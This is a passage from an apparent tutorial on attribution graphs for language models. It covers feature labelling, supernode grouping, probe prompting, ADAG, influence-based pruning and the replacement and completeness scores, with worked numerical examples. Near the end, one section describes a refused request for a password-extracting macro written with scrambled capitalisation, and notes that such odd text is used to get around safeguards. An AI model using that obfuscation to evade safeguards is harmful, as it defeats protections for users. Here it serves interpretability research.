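because both sides contain the same four contributions. If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, both terms on the left exceed the threshold, so at least one term on the right must exceed it too. The feature would then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose sums are 4 and 6. A feature for "the sum is 5" therefore needs other features between it and the digits. So when a name seems to do too much in one step, the reader should check the inputs again.

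Ameisen and colleagues made other mistakes in naming these features. They had trouble distinguishing features for rough sizes at different scales. They also couldn't always tell whether a feature really responded to only a few inputs or those inputs were just common in the dataset. They point out that the problem is likely to be worse for subjects such as refusals, where no plot can show every case.

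### When to group features

The graph for a short factual prompt can contain several features that a reader would consider one idea, and supernodes group them. In the acronym graph from *Circuit Tracing*, three features were active on "Digital", responding to different capitalisations and contexts of the word. Ameisen and colleagues grouped them into one supernode because these differences did not matter for the acronym, which only needed the letter D, and all three features had positive edges to the same later nodes.

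Their conditions for a good group are fairly loose. The members should generally promote each other, and their effects on later nodes should have the same sign. Beyond that, they grouped features by similar contexts, outputs or edges, depending on the claim they wanted to illustrate. They tried clustering features automatically by decoder vector and by position in the graph, but no method produced all the groups they needed. They did not measure the quality of the groups and left readers to judge whether the groups made sense.

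The requirement about signs exists because grouping can hide opposing effects. If one member adds 2.0 to "say Austin" and another subtracts 1.5, the group's net effect is +0.5, so it looks unimportant even though both members have strong effects. Grouping also hides the order of events within a group. When six "Texas" features at different layers become one box, a reader can no longer see whether the early ones activate the late ones. A box can also include features whose meanings don't match its label, like the "synergy" feature under "Michael Jordan".

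Groups are also hard to reuse on another prompt. The features that represent "Texas" in a question about Dallas may only partly overlap with those in a question about Houston, a problem related to feature splitting. Two graphs can therefore have boxes with the same label but few features in common.

Two careful readers can propose different circuits from the same graph without either making a mistake. For example, a feature might respond to Dallas, Houston and San Antonio and have a strong edge to "say Austin". One reader groups it under "Dallas" because that is the word it is active on in this prompt, and so reports a shortcut from "Dallas" to "say Austin". Another groups it under "Texas" because it responds to cities in that state, and so reports a step through Texas. To make the disagreement visible, each reader needs to list the features in every group and say why they belong together.

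### How long a graph takes to read

After pruning, a graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Birardi and Paulo write that an experienced circuit tracer reportedly needs about two hours per prompt. Their source is the first part of *Attribution Graphs for Dummies*, a 2025 video discussion with Jack Lindsey, Emmanuel Ameisen, Tom McGrath and Neel Nanda. Lindsey and Ameisen helped invent the method, so the estimate deserves some weight, but Birardi and Paulo cite no study that timed readers. They also don't say whether the two hours include steering experiments, or how long a beginner would need.

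In *Graph for LLM (2)*, the blogger DDigimon describes taking much longer, a full month, to work out the whole process. That included learning to train transcoders and run the code, most of which a user of the browser explorer can skip.

### Probe prompting

Birardi and Paulo's method, first released in 2025, automates testing a feature on other sentences. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five short probe prompts about them, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The probes have a similar structure but different content. The program then records where each feature in the graph is most active in each probe.

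The program uses fixed rules to turn these records into names. If a feature peaks on the same word in at least 80% of the probes, the program names it after that word. If a feature at layer 7 or later reliably peaks on small words such as "is" and "the", the program labels it a "say" feature and names it after the nearest suitable content word within seven tokens. Two other rules cover features that respond to a family of related words and features that are active across most of the sentence. Features with the same type and name form a supernode. Because every decision depends on a threshold, a user can see why a feature is in a group and move it.

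For the Dallas prompt, the graph had 1,182 features, and the program placed 458 of them in eight groups, including "Texas", "Dallas" and "Say (Austin)". Generating the graph, measuring the features and grouping them takes 14 to 24 minutes on one GPU.

To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo tried to swap one answer for another in Gemma-2-2B. They suppressed the groups for one state and amplified those for a second, then checked whether the model's continuation contained the second state's capital. They did the same for book authors, company founders and painters' first names. As a control, they used the same number of random features at each layer, drawn from outside the relevant groups.

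| Subject | Swaps tried | Success with named groups | Success with random features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US state capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Painters' first names | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

A second control used the features with the most influence in the graph, regardless of their names. It succeeded in 4.2% of the swaps for capitals and 4.4% for authors. This is good evidence that the groups capture more than the importance of their members.

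The success rates are generous, though, because the program tried seven combinations of groups for each swap, searched for a better strength when the default failed, and kept the best result. With all three groups at the default strength, the rate for capitals was about 31%. The best single combination, which used the state and capital groups but not the city group, reached 43.6%. The random features also had several attempts per swap, but fewer.

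Some failures show that a label was too broad, which a reader would have had no reason to suspect from the label alone. One attempt to switch the answer to the capital of Kansas produced Hutchinson, another city in the state, instead of Topeka. The "Kansas" group seems to have stood for cities in Kansas. In another case, features labelled as a company made the model name the company's product.

Birardi and Paulo also compared their automatic groups with groups made by hand. On the graph page that accompanies Lindsey and colleagues' review, a user named mh2parker sorted features of the Dallas graph into five groups, with 21 features in total according to the paper's main text and 22 according to its appendix. With Dallas as the target and each of the other 49 states as the source, the automatic groups produced "Austin" for 40 states and the human groups for 38. Swaps with the human groups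 amplified an average of 4 features at a time, compared with 96.5 for the automatic groups. When Birardi and Paulo shuffled the labels on the human-chosen features, none of the 49 swaps worked, so the result depended on how the features were grouped as well as which ones were chosen.

The automatic subgraph also scored higher than the human one on replacement (0.53 against 0.30) and completeness (0.83 against 0.70). Completeness is the share of nodes' inputs, weighted by each node's influence, that doesn't come from error nodes. In both of a subgraph's scores, features outside the groups count as errors, so a selection of 458 features has a large advantage over one of 21. Also, the hand-annotated graph uses the explorer's default per-layer transcoders, while the program used a much larger cross-layer set. The scores therefore don't show which grouping is better.

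All four subjects involve two-step factual questions in English. When Birardi and Paulo tried a French prompt, the rules failed until they added French function words.

### ADAG

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates both the grouping and the descriptions. The work mainly uses Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with the model's own MLP neurons as units instead of transcoder features, although the method could use either.

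ADAG describes each neuron by two lists, one showing how much each prompt token contributed to the neuron's activation and the other showing how much the neuron contributed to each candidate next token. The usual evidence, top example texts and promoted tokens, mostly shows what happens near the token where a neuron is active. But Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens explain a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. In later layers, more of the cause is further back in the prompt.

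The program groups neurons that are alike on both lists. If a is the similarity of two neurons' inputs and b the similarity of their outputs, with negative values set to zero, their overall similarity on a prompt is

2ab / (a + b)

Two neurons with similar inputs (0.9) but dissimilar outputs (0.1) score 0.18, where an ordinary average would give 0.5. If their outputs point in opposite directions, they score zero. This scoring is meant to prevent the hidden conflicts described above. With 64 groups on a set of questions about state capitals, pairs with entirely opposite effects made up 0.0% of the pairs within groups, compared with 10.3% for k-means, a standard clustering method. However, the groups were not sharply separate. Their silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when groups are compact and far apart, was 0.19.

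A language model then writes a description of each group's inputs and another of its outputs. A second language model predicts the group's values from each description, and the description's score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. Arora and colleagues compared the first model's descriptions with an expert's on eight groups that people had made for the Texas question. For inputs, the model averaged 0.774 and the expert 0.779. For outputs, the model did much better, averaging 0.812 against the expert's 0.648.

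That comparison favours the program in one respect, because the program kept the best of 20 descriptions for each group. The judge was also a language model, so the scores measure how useful a description is to a language model, which may differ from its usefulness to a person.

On the capitals questions, ADAG produced sensible groups without anyone choosing their members. Switching off one of them, "Dallas Texas", lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%, so the group clearly matters for the answer. But since its name covers both the city and the state, it can't show whether the model first recognised Dallas and then worked out Texas, which is what most readers want to learn from this graph.

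### What is left for a person to judge

In both methods, a person chooses the level of detail. In ADAG, the researcher sets the number of groups by hand. In probe prompting, the researchers set the thresholds by trial and error on a few early circuits, and they also chose to use four types. Standard clustering methods, which they ran on the same measurements, favoured between 8 and 13 types.

How finely to group features depends on the question. A single "Dallas Texas" group is enough to test whether the location affects the answer. To test whether the model identifies the state as an intermediate step, the reader has to split the group into Dallas and Texas, and then decide where to put each feature that responds to several Texan cities. The reader also has to check the group names against new examples, especially ones where a name and the most plausible alternative would lead to different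 predictions.

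## What does pruning remove from the graph?

A program prunes the graph before readers follow its edges and group its features, because the full graph is too large to read. With roughly a hundred active features per token, a ten-token prompt has about 1,000 features and up to half a million pairs that an edge could connect. Ameisen and colleagues report that even short prompts can produce graphs with millions of edges.

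Pruning keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output, and the explorer draws only those. A feature can therefore be missing from the picture although it was active on the prompt. (Inactive features were never in the graph, so pruning doesn't affect them.)

### From edge weights to influence

An edge shows only a direct effect, but many features affect the output mainly through other features. If a program kept only the nodes with the strongest direct edges to the output, it would cut most of the early steps. Influence counts every path from a node to the output. The calculation has four steps:

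1. Take the absolute value of every edge weight, so that −0.5 counts as 0.5.
2. Divide the edges into each node by their total, so that each node's inputs sum to 1.
3. Multiply the resulting shares along each path, and add up all the paths between each pair of nodes.
4. For each node, average its influence on the output nodes, weighted by the probability of each output.

For the "Texas" feature in the worked preactivation, the first two steps give shares of 0.4 for the token "Dallas", 0.3 and 0.1 for the two earlier features, and 0.2 for the error node.

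For the third step, the program puts the shares in a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source. A contains the paths with one edge. Its square, A², contains the paths with two edges, because each entry adds up the products of two shares over every node that could lie in between. A³ does the same for three edges, and so on. The total over all paths is

B = A + A² + A³ + …

The series comes to an end because edges only run forwards through the model, so a path can't loop. The program doesn't need to calculate the powers one by one, either. Multiplying I + A + A² + … by I − A cancels everything except I, the identity matrix (the matrix equivalent of the number 1). It follows that

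B = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The fourth step matters to anyone interested in an unlikely candidate. For one wording of the Dallas question, Hanna and colleagues report that Gemma-2-2B gave "Austin" a probability of 44.1% and "Fort" 3.6%. A feature that supplied all the input to "Fort" and affected nothing else would have an influence of 0.036, while a feature that supplied only a tenth of the input to "Austin" would have an influence of 0.044. Pruning may therefore remove most of the explanation for why "Fort" was a candidate.

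### A small graph worked by hand

Take an invented graph with one output L, three features F1, F2 and F3, a token E and an error node R. To keep the sums simple, L has a probability of 1 and R stands for all the error in the graph. After the first two steps, the shares are:

| Target | From F1 | From F2 | From F3 | From E | From R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | – | 0.1 |
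| F2 | 0.5 | – | – | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| F1 | – | – | – | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| F3 | – | – | – | 1.0 | – |

Influence is easiest to calculate by hand by working backwards from L, because a node's influence, once calculated, already includes all of that node's routes to the output.

- F2 = 0.6
- F1 = 0.2 + (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.5
- F3 = 0.1
- E = (0.6 × 0.3) + (0.5 × 0.7) + (0.1 × 1.0) = 0.63
- R = 0.1 + (0.6 × 0.2) + (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.37

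F1's direct edge to L is a third as large as F2's, but its influence is nearly as large because it also affects L through F2. The values for E and R add up to 1, since every path traced back from L ends at one of them. E's value, 0.63, is therefore the graph's replacement score.

The program then ranks the nodes. Counting features only, the influences total 1.2. F2 supplies 50% of that, F2 and F1 together supply 91.7%, and F3 brings the total to 100%. With a threshold of 80%, the program keeps adding features until it reaches 80%, which happens at F1, and drops F3. (Ranking E and R along with the features also drops F3 and nothing else.)

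Ameisen and colleagues' pseudocode has two errors, so it is better to program this from the description in words. The pseudocode keeps nodes only while the running total is at or below the threshold, so on the features in this example it would drop F1 as well. It also multiplies B and the output weights in the wrong order, which gives every node an influence of zero.

Next, the program prunes edges. It recalculates the shares and influences for the nodes that are left, so F2 now supplies 0.6 of the remaining 0.9 units of input to L, a share of 0.67. Each edge's score is its share multiplied by the influence of its target, where L has an influence of 1. An edge that supplies most of the input to a node with little influence therefore scores low.

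Eight edges remain in the example. The highest score is 0.67, for the edge from F2 to L, and the lowest is 0.11, for the edge from R to L. A threshold of 98% keeps all eight, but one of 90% drops the edge from R to L. The graph would then show only features feeding into L, although some of L's input came from error. So a node may have error input even when the graph shows none.

To score a pruned graph fairly, the program has to count what it removed. Otherwise, it could get a perfect replacement score just by deleting the error nodes. Lindsey and colleagues add each removed feature's output to the error node at the same layer and position. In the example, this moves F3's 0.1 to R (assuming that F3 and R push L in the same direction), and the replacement score falls from 0.63 to 0.53.

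### How much the usual thresholds remove

Ameisen and colleagues keep nodes up to about 80% of the influence, then edges up to about 98% of what remains. They call these thresholds arbitrary and chose them by hand to preserve the important paths while making the graph small enough to read. *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, the package page for the circuit-tracer library, lists the same two numbers as defaults, but the code example published by Hanna and colleagues uses 0.95 for edges. The threshold is the share of influence to keep, so a threshold of 0.95 removes less than one of 0.8.

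A threshold of 80% doesn't mean that the graph explains 80% of the output. Ameisen and colleagues describe it that way only "very roughly speaking", and the small example shows why. The features' influences add up to 1.2, more than the whole input to L, because the path from E through F1 and F2 counts once for F1 and again for F2. So F3 supplies 10% of the input to L but has only 8.3% of the total feature influence.

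The double counting grows with path length. For the Zagreb and Copenhagen prompt, Ameisen and colleagues measured an average path length of 2.3 with their cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders (PLTs). The same threshold can therefore prune the two kinds of graph differently, and a setting that works well for the graphs in Anthropic's paper may not suit the explorer's default graphs for Gemma.

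To show what the threshold does in practice, Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one acronym prompt (apparently "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG") at four settings:

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Lowering the pruning threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.04, while lowering it from 0.8 to 0.7 removes only 28 nodes but reduces completeness by 0.12. On average, each node removed in the second case contributes about ten times as much to completeness as each node removed in the first. The default of 0.8 already has a noticeable effect, since completeness falls by 0.13 between 0.9 and 0.8. The 55-node graph is much easier to read at first than the 137-node graph, but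 a reader who wants to check a conclusion has good reason to look at the larger one too.

These numbers come from a single short prompt, so they are only a rough guide to other graphs. Ameisen and colleagues found that pruning with the default settings typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500, depending on the length of the prompt. Most of the reduction in edges comes from removing nodes. If a tenth of the nodes remain and are as densely connected as before, about a hundredth of the edges remain. The edge threshold then needs to remove about four in five of those to reach the 500-fold reduction.

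### What a ranking by influence can miss

Pruning scores each node separately, so it can remove many weak effects that matter together. If one feature supplies 5% of the input to an output and 100 others supply 0.2% each, the program ranks the single feature first and may cut all the others, although together they supply 20%.

This is more likely when a transcoder splits one idea across many features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each feature they found was active on only some. Features in larger CLTs also tended to be more specific. An idea that appears as one strong feature in a small transcoder may therefore appear as several weak ones in a large transcoder, and some of those may be pruned.

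Another problem is that the ranking ignores signs. In the small graph, F1 has a direct effect of size 0.2 on L and an effect of size 0.3 through F2. If both routes raise L, the combined effect is +0.5. If F1 raises L directly but suppresses F2, the combined effect is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. F1 has an influence of 0.5 in both cases. A node with high influence is therefore involved in producing the output, but it may help the output, hurt it, or do some of both.

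Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero as an alternative to taking absolute values. This would stop opposing routes from looking like reinforcing ones, but it would also remove suppression from the ranking. Lindsey and colleagues list finding the important suppressive edges as one of the field's open questions.

The edges in the finished graph keep their signs. In the graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", for example, basketball features have positive edges to "basketball" and negative edges to "football". A reader can check the signs only along paths that the program kept.

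A feature can also have high influence when it supports several answers equally well. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because the word after it is "accountant". The features for the planned word carried only a modest share of the influence. But when a model had failed on a sentence that needed "an", multiplying those features by five greatly improved its performance, while multiplying random features didn't help. They think much of the influence goes through features that detect the need for an article and promote "a" and "an" alike.

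Pruning could mislead a reader by removing the feature that decides between two tokens. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an article feature adds 5.0 to the logits of both "a" and "an", and an "accountant" feature adds 1.0 to "an" only. The article feature then supplies 83% of the input to "an", which reaches the 80% threshold by itself, so the program drops "accountant", even though it is the only reason that "an" beats "a". A graph for the difference between the two logits avoids this, because the article feature's effects cancel out and "accountant" supplies the whole difference. In the study, the planning features were still visible in the graphs after pruning.

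Some evidence suggests that the ranking is sensible overall. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in turn and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. Influence predicted the size of the change better than direct edge weight did, and both did better than the feature's activation. They also compared the influence of one feature on another with the effect on the second of switching off the first, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. Pruning would wrongly remove connections that combine low influence with a large effect, and there were few of these in the three examples they plotted. But they switched off one feature at a time, so the tests don't show what is lost when pruning removes hundreds of weak features together.

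### What the reader leaves out

When readers pin nodes to build a smaller graph, they make a further selection with different rules. Hanna and colleagues' link to the Dallas graph sets the pruning threshold to 0.6, well below the default. Someone then pinned 26 of the remaining nodes: the output, the tokens "capital", "state" and "Dallas", and 22 features.

The program applies the same measure to every node, whereas a person chooses the nodes that help to answer a question. For an addition prompt, Ameisen and colleagues might leave out features that recognise a maths problem. These features are necessary, but they don't explain how the model adds two particular numbers. Because their diagrams often omit such "boring" parts, they chose not to measure sufficiency, meaning how fully the selected nodes account for the output by themselves.

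That is a reasonable choice for an illustration, but the scores of a pruned graph don't apply to a diagram that someone made from it. A completeness of 0.70 for a graph of 55 nodes doesn't measure how complete a figure with only a dozen of them is. Ameisen and colleagues leave a better method to future work. They suggest, as one possibility, comparing related prompts and setting aside the features that are active on all of them. For sums, this would remove the maths-problem features by a stated rule instead of by personal judgement.

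### Sparse training or more pruning?

Training a transcoder with a stronger sparsity penalty can also produce a small graph, because fewer features are active before any pruning. In August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues compared this approach with pruning on GPT-2. They took transcoders of the same design that differed in how many features were active per token, pruned their graphs at various thresholds, and compared replacement scores for graphs of similar final size.

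Scores were highest when the sparsity came partly from training the transcoder and partly from pruning. They were lower when the transcoder was already as sparse as the final graph should be, or when pruning had to remove too many features. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that a transcoder should have about 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph. For about 10 features per token after pruning, that means training for 50 to 100.

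A likely reason is that training produces one set of features for all text, while pruning can use information about the particular prompt. If the penalty is too strong, the transcoder may fail to represent something that one prompt depends on, and no pruning threshold can recover it. The estimate comes from a small, old model, so the exact range may not apply to Gemma or Qwen.

Users of the explorer can sometimes choose between transcoder sets, but for a given set, they can control the trade-off only through the threshold. The finding means that pruning most of the active features isn't a sign of a bad transcoder.

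### Comparing two thresholds

The simplest check on a proposed circuit is to look at the same graph with less pruning. The prompt, model and transcoder set should stay the same, so that any difference comes from the pruning threshold.

A user can adjust the filtering while viewing a graph in the explorer. Hanna and colleagues describe this control as a way to make the graph even sparser, so it can't restore nodes that the program removed when it created the file. To see those nodes, the user has to make a new graph with a higher threshold. Shared links need care because the threshold is part of the web address. The Dallas link contains "pruningThreshold=0.6", while a link for a Spanish prompt about Michael Jordan uses 0.7.

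The library computes the graph and prunes it in separate steps, so a user can save the full graph once, then create several versions by changing node_threshold and edge_threshold in the function that prepares the files for viewing. A sensible first comparison is between node thresholds of 0.8 and 0.95, with the edge threshold kept at 0.98. Changing both thresholds at once would make it hard to tell whether a new path appeared because a node came back or because an edge did.

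Raising the threshold doesn't change the library's default limit of 7,500 features. A prompt would reach this limit at around 75 tokens, so it rarely matters for short factual questions. For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues describe a method that starts at the output and repeatedly traces back from the most influential nodes found so far. It treats unexplored nodes as error.

When comparing two versions of the graph, it helps to start by looking for new inputs to the nodes in the proposed circuit. For the Dallas question, the reader might check whether "say Austin" receives input from features that weren't visible before, and whether those features belong to the Texas route, the shortcut, or neither. If many of the new features have similar meanings, they may matter as a group even though each is weak, and the reader can add up their edges to check.

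In the small graph, every threshold above 50% and up to 91.7% keeps the same two features. A reader who tried 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% would get the same answer four times, and F3 would come back only at 95%. Agreement between several thresholds is therefore weak evidence if none of them is high. It also can't reveal mistakes in the ranking, since every version uses the same influence scores and ignores signs.

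Claims that something is absent need this check most. If a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" appears at 0.6, it will still be there at 0.95, although it may look less important among the additional nodes. But if the graph at 0.6 shows no shortcut from "Dallas" to "say Austin", pruning may have removed it. Before reporting that the model doesn't use the shortcut, the reader should look for it in the full graph, which includes even the weakest edges.

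## How much of the computation do error nodes leave unexplained?

An attribution graph always ends at the original model's answer, even when its features are poor, because the local replacement model adds every transcoder error back in. Each layer therefore receives exactly the input it had in the original run, so errors can't build up from one layer to the next.

A reader therefore can't judge how well the features explain the output "Austin" from its position at the top of a graph. Researchers test this by running the replacement model without the error terms or by measuring how much of the influence in a graph comes from error nodes.

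### Running the model without error terms

The replacement model with the largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) chose the same top token as the original 18-layer model on 50% of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues call this a "hard" evaluation because a single error anywhere in the computation can severely degrade the result.

The 50% agreement depends on the choice of prompts, so it isn't an estimate for ordinary text. The prompts were short pieces of text from the Pile, a public dataset, without its books. One ends with "work in her lab over the", and the next word is "summer". Ameisen and colleagues left out prompts that the original model got wrong or answered very confidently. Including the confident answers would probably have raised the agreement, because they are easier to match. Including the wrong ones might have lowered it, because the model is often unsure about those.

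It also doesn't mean that features explain half of the computation. Agreement on the top token is all or nothing. If the original model gives "summer" 41% and "year" 39%, a tiny error can reverse their order. On another prompt, a large error might leave the top token unchanged. KL divergence avoids this problem by comparing all the probabilities. It is zero when two models give identical probabilities and grows as the probabilities differ more.

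Agreement was higher for larger CLTs and lower for per-layer transcoders (PLTs), so the 50% figure may not hold for the explorer's default graphs. Gemma 3 may be a particularly hard case. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found a higher KL divergence for Gemma 3 transcoders than for matched Llama and Qwen transcoders with a similar number of active features. The paper links this to an extra normalisation step that Gemma 3 applies after each MLP layer.

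### Calculating the two scores

The replacement score and the completeness score measure how much one graph depends on error nodes. Both use the influence values from pruning.

Replacement is the share of influence that traces back to prompt tokens. Completeness is the share of nodes' inputs, weighted by influence, that doesn't come from error nodes.

The small graph from the pruning example has one output L, three features, a token E and an error node R. Multiplying the error share of each node's input by that node's influence shows where the error comes in:

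| Node | Share of input from error | Influence of the node | Error entering here |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| F2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| F1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| F3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total | | 2.2 | 0.37 |

The total error, 0.37, is the same as R's influence. The two scores are

replacement = 1 − 0.37 = 0.63

completeness = 1 − 0.37 / 2.2 = 0.83

The 2.2 is the average number of edges a path crosses before it reaches E or R, if we trace it back from L and choose each input with a probability equal to its share. Completeness is the chance that an average step avoids error, while replacement is the chance of avoiding error all the way back to the prompt. This is why completeness is usually higher. Ameisen and colleagues describe completeness as giving more "partial credit".

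If we prune F3 and count its effect as error, the replacement score falls to 0.53, as in the pruning example. The total error is then 0.47 and the total weight is 2.1, so the completeness score falls to about 0.78.

Completeness scores from different programs may not be comparable, because programs may treat tokens and error nodes, which have no inputs, differently. The calculation above leaves both out. If a program counted them as nodes with no error input, the total weight in the first graph would be 3.2 and completeness would be 0.88, but the replacement score would stay the same. Before comparing completeness scores from Hanna and colleagues' library with published ones, readers can check how the library treats these nodes in graph.py, which its package page lists as the file with the influence calculations.

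### Scores on real graphs

Ameisen and colleagues give scores for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone".

| Transcoder | Replacement | Completeness | Average steps back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLT | 0.61 | 0.80 | 2.0 |
| PLT | 0.37 | 0.78 | 2.9 |

The last column can be calculated from the other two, assuming that the completeness score leaves out tokens and error nodes. For the CLT, error accounts for 0.39 of the influence and 0.20 of an average step, so the last column is 0.39 / 0.20, or about 2.0.

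In both graphs, a step back leads to an error node about a fifth of the time on average. The PLT graph has a much lower replacement score mainly because its paths are longer, so they have more chances to reach an error node before the prompt. A PLT graph may therefore account well for what feeds a particular feature, yet leave most routes from the prompt to the answer incomplete. These graphs cover only one prompt, but CLTs also had better average scores on Ameisen and colleagues' 260 evaluation prompts.

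These figures don't apply to the explorer's graphs, which come from other models and transcoders. For Gemma-2-2B, Birardi and Paulo compared two Dallas subgraphs, which had replacement scores of 0.53 with a large CLT and 0.30 with the default PLTs. These scores are a rough lower limit for the complete graphs, which should score higher because they include the features outside the groups. There don't seem to be published averages for the explorer's Qwen3 or Gemma 3 graphs, but Neuronpedia calculates both scores, so a user can look them up for a particular graph.

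Researchers have also published scores for open models outside the explorer. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which introduces a library for training CLTs, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. A GPT-2 graph for the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is' had a replacement score of 0.77. These scores are higher than those for the telephone prompt, but they come from different models and prompts, so the difference doesn't show that the transcoders are better.

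### Reconstruction error

Researchers can measure reconstruction error without building attribution graphs. Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised error of about 11.5% for their largest CLT on the 18-layer model. The error was 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, even though its CLT had more features (30 million, compared with 10 million) and more of them were active per token (235 on average, compared with 88).

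If these are squared errors, like the ones CLTs minimise in training, the missing part is larger than it first appears, because the length of the error vector depends on the square root of the squared error. The square root of 0.115 is 0.34, so the typical error vector is about a third as long as the vector the transcoder is trained to reproduce. For Haiku, it is nearly half as long.

Reconstruction error is an average over many texts, so it doesn't show whether the missing part affects the answer to a given prompt. For example, the two CLT-Forge models had replacement scores of about 0.8, even though their transcoders explained only about 70% to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs.

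Lindsey and colleagues found that, among transcoders of the same design, those with lower reconstruction error tend to have higher replacement scores. The relationship differs between designs, and adding skip connections lowers the replacement score at a given reconstruction error. They suggest this is because the skip connection, which is linear, passes on errors from earlier layers. Everything the skip connection gets right lowers the reconstruction error, including the part it computes from those earlier errors, but only the part that comes from features raises the replacement score.

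The number of active features also affects the scores. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) uses the same 100 prompts to compare four ways of choosing which transcoder features are active. The best method scored 0.617 on replacement and 0.902 on completeness, with 360 active features per token. The method with the worst reconstruction still came second on replacement. The paper attributes this to its larger number of active features, 452 per token, which gave the graph more paths through features. A graph can therefore score higher because it has more features to read, rather than because each feature is better.

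### When error nodes hide the answer

In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, error nodes hide almost everything a reader would want to know. The prompt, written with scrambled letters and random capitals ("passwords" becomes "pASWORdS"), asks for an Office macro that finds and extracts passwords, and the model refuses.

The graph contains features related to refusal on the tokens that introduce the model's reply. But nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so nobody can use the graph to trace these features back to their cause. The refusal may be a response to the word "passwords" despite its scrambled spelling, to the purpose of the whole request, or to the scrambling itself.

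Ameisen and colleagues don't find this surprising, because the prompt is very different from typical text and the CLT is likely to reconstruct the model's activity poorly. The language model itself still processed the prompt well enough to refuse. Poor reconstruction of this kind is a serious drawback for safety research, since people often use strange text to get around a model's safeguards, and graphs may explain the least about those prompts.

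Ordinary prompts can have the same problem. In their August 2025 review, which covered work by several groups on mostly small models, Lindsey and colleagues wrote that error nodes are "in many cases" so common that researchers can't trace the important circuits, though they didn't say how many cases. Hanna and colleagues warn that a graph may miss important mechanisms when much of its flow starts at error nodes. A beginner whose graph leads mostly to error nodes hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

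Larger transcoders can help, because part of the error comes from concepts that a transcoder has no feature for. In Ameisen and colleagues' tests, switching from PLTs to CLTs improved the scores the most. Adding features also helped a lot, but with diminishing returns.

### Why a high score isn't enough

Neither score uses the names of the features. In the addition circuit, a feature for adding 6 and 9 was wrongly labeled "the sum ends in 5", and correcting that label wouldn't have changed either score. Ameisen and colleagues consider the gap between what people think a feature represents and what it actually represents to be another major source of error, and error nodes don't account for it.

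A graph can have perfect scores and still be nearly useless. The output of a standard MLP layer is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions plus a constant, so a graph that used every neuron as a feature would need no error nodes and would score 1.0 on both measures. But it would have a huge number of nodes, many of which would respond to several unrelated concepts, so the scores are useful only for comparing graphs that people can read.

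A small error edge can also hide large effects, because it combines the effects of everything the transcoder missed at one layer and position into a single number. Suppose a missing concept adds 3.0 to a feature's preactivation and other inaccuracies subtract 2.9. The edge from the error node is 0.1, so the error has little effect on either score.

A transcoder might reproduce every MLP output in its training data but compute those outputs through different steps than the original model uses. This is known as the problem of mechanistic faithfulness.

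### Better outputs with a lower score

Lindsey and colleagues tested whether making the replacement model more like the original also reduces the error in its graphs. Using GPT-2 and PLTs with skip connections, they put all the transcoders into the model at once, without error terms. They then trained the transcoders further to reduce both the reconstruction error at each layer and the KL divergence between the replacement model's output and the original's.

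| Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KL divergence | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Unexplained variance | 0.226 | 0.23 |
| Replacement score | 0.723 | 0.705 |

The replacement model's outputs got much closer to the original's, but the replacement score fell slightly.

A likely reason is that transcoders can learn to compensate for each other's errors. Suppose two layers of the original model add 6 and 4 to a logit, for a total of 10, and their transcoders add 5 and 4, for a total of 9. Further training could raise the second transcoder's contribution to 5, which makes the total correct but the second transcoder wrong by 1. Error nodes measure the difference between each transcoder and its own layer, so the graph now has two errors of size 1 instead of one.

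The slight rise in unexplained variance fits this explanation, although Lindsey and colleagues didn't test it. They thought putting more weight on reconstruction might have worked better. The experiment shows that a replacement model can predict the original's output better without giving a more complete graph. But the fall of 0.018 is small and comes from one model, so this kind of training may not always make graphs worse.

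### Finding the error that affects a claim

The scores describe a whole graph, but a reader usually wants to defend one path through it. A graph with a low score can still support a claim about a well-explained part, and a graph with a high score can have a gap at the one step that matters. For a proposed circuit, the reader can check this as follows:

1. Generate the graph with a high node threshold, such as 0.95, and note both scores.
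2. Select each node in the proposed path and look for error nodes among its inputs.
3. Write down the layer and token position of the largest ones.
4. Work out what share of the node's input comes from error.
5. Check whether the node would still be active without that input.

The high threshold matters because error is spread over many nodes. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, so the 11-token Dallas prompt can have up to 286 error nodes. Pruning may remove many of these individually even if their combined effect matters.

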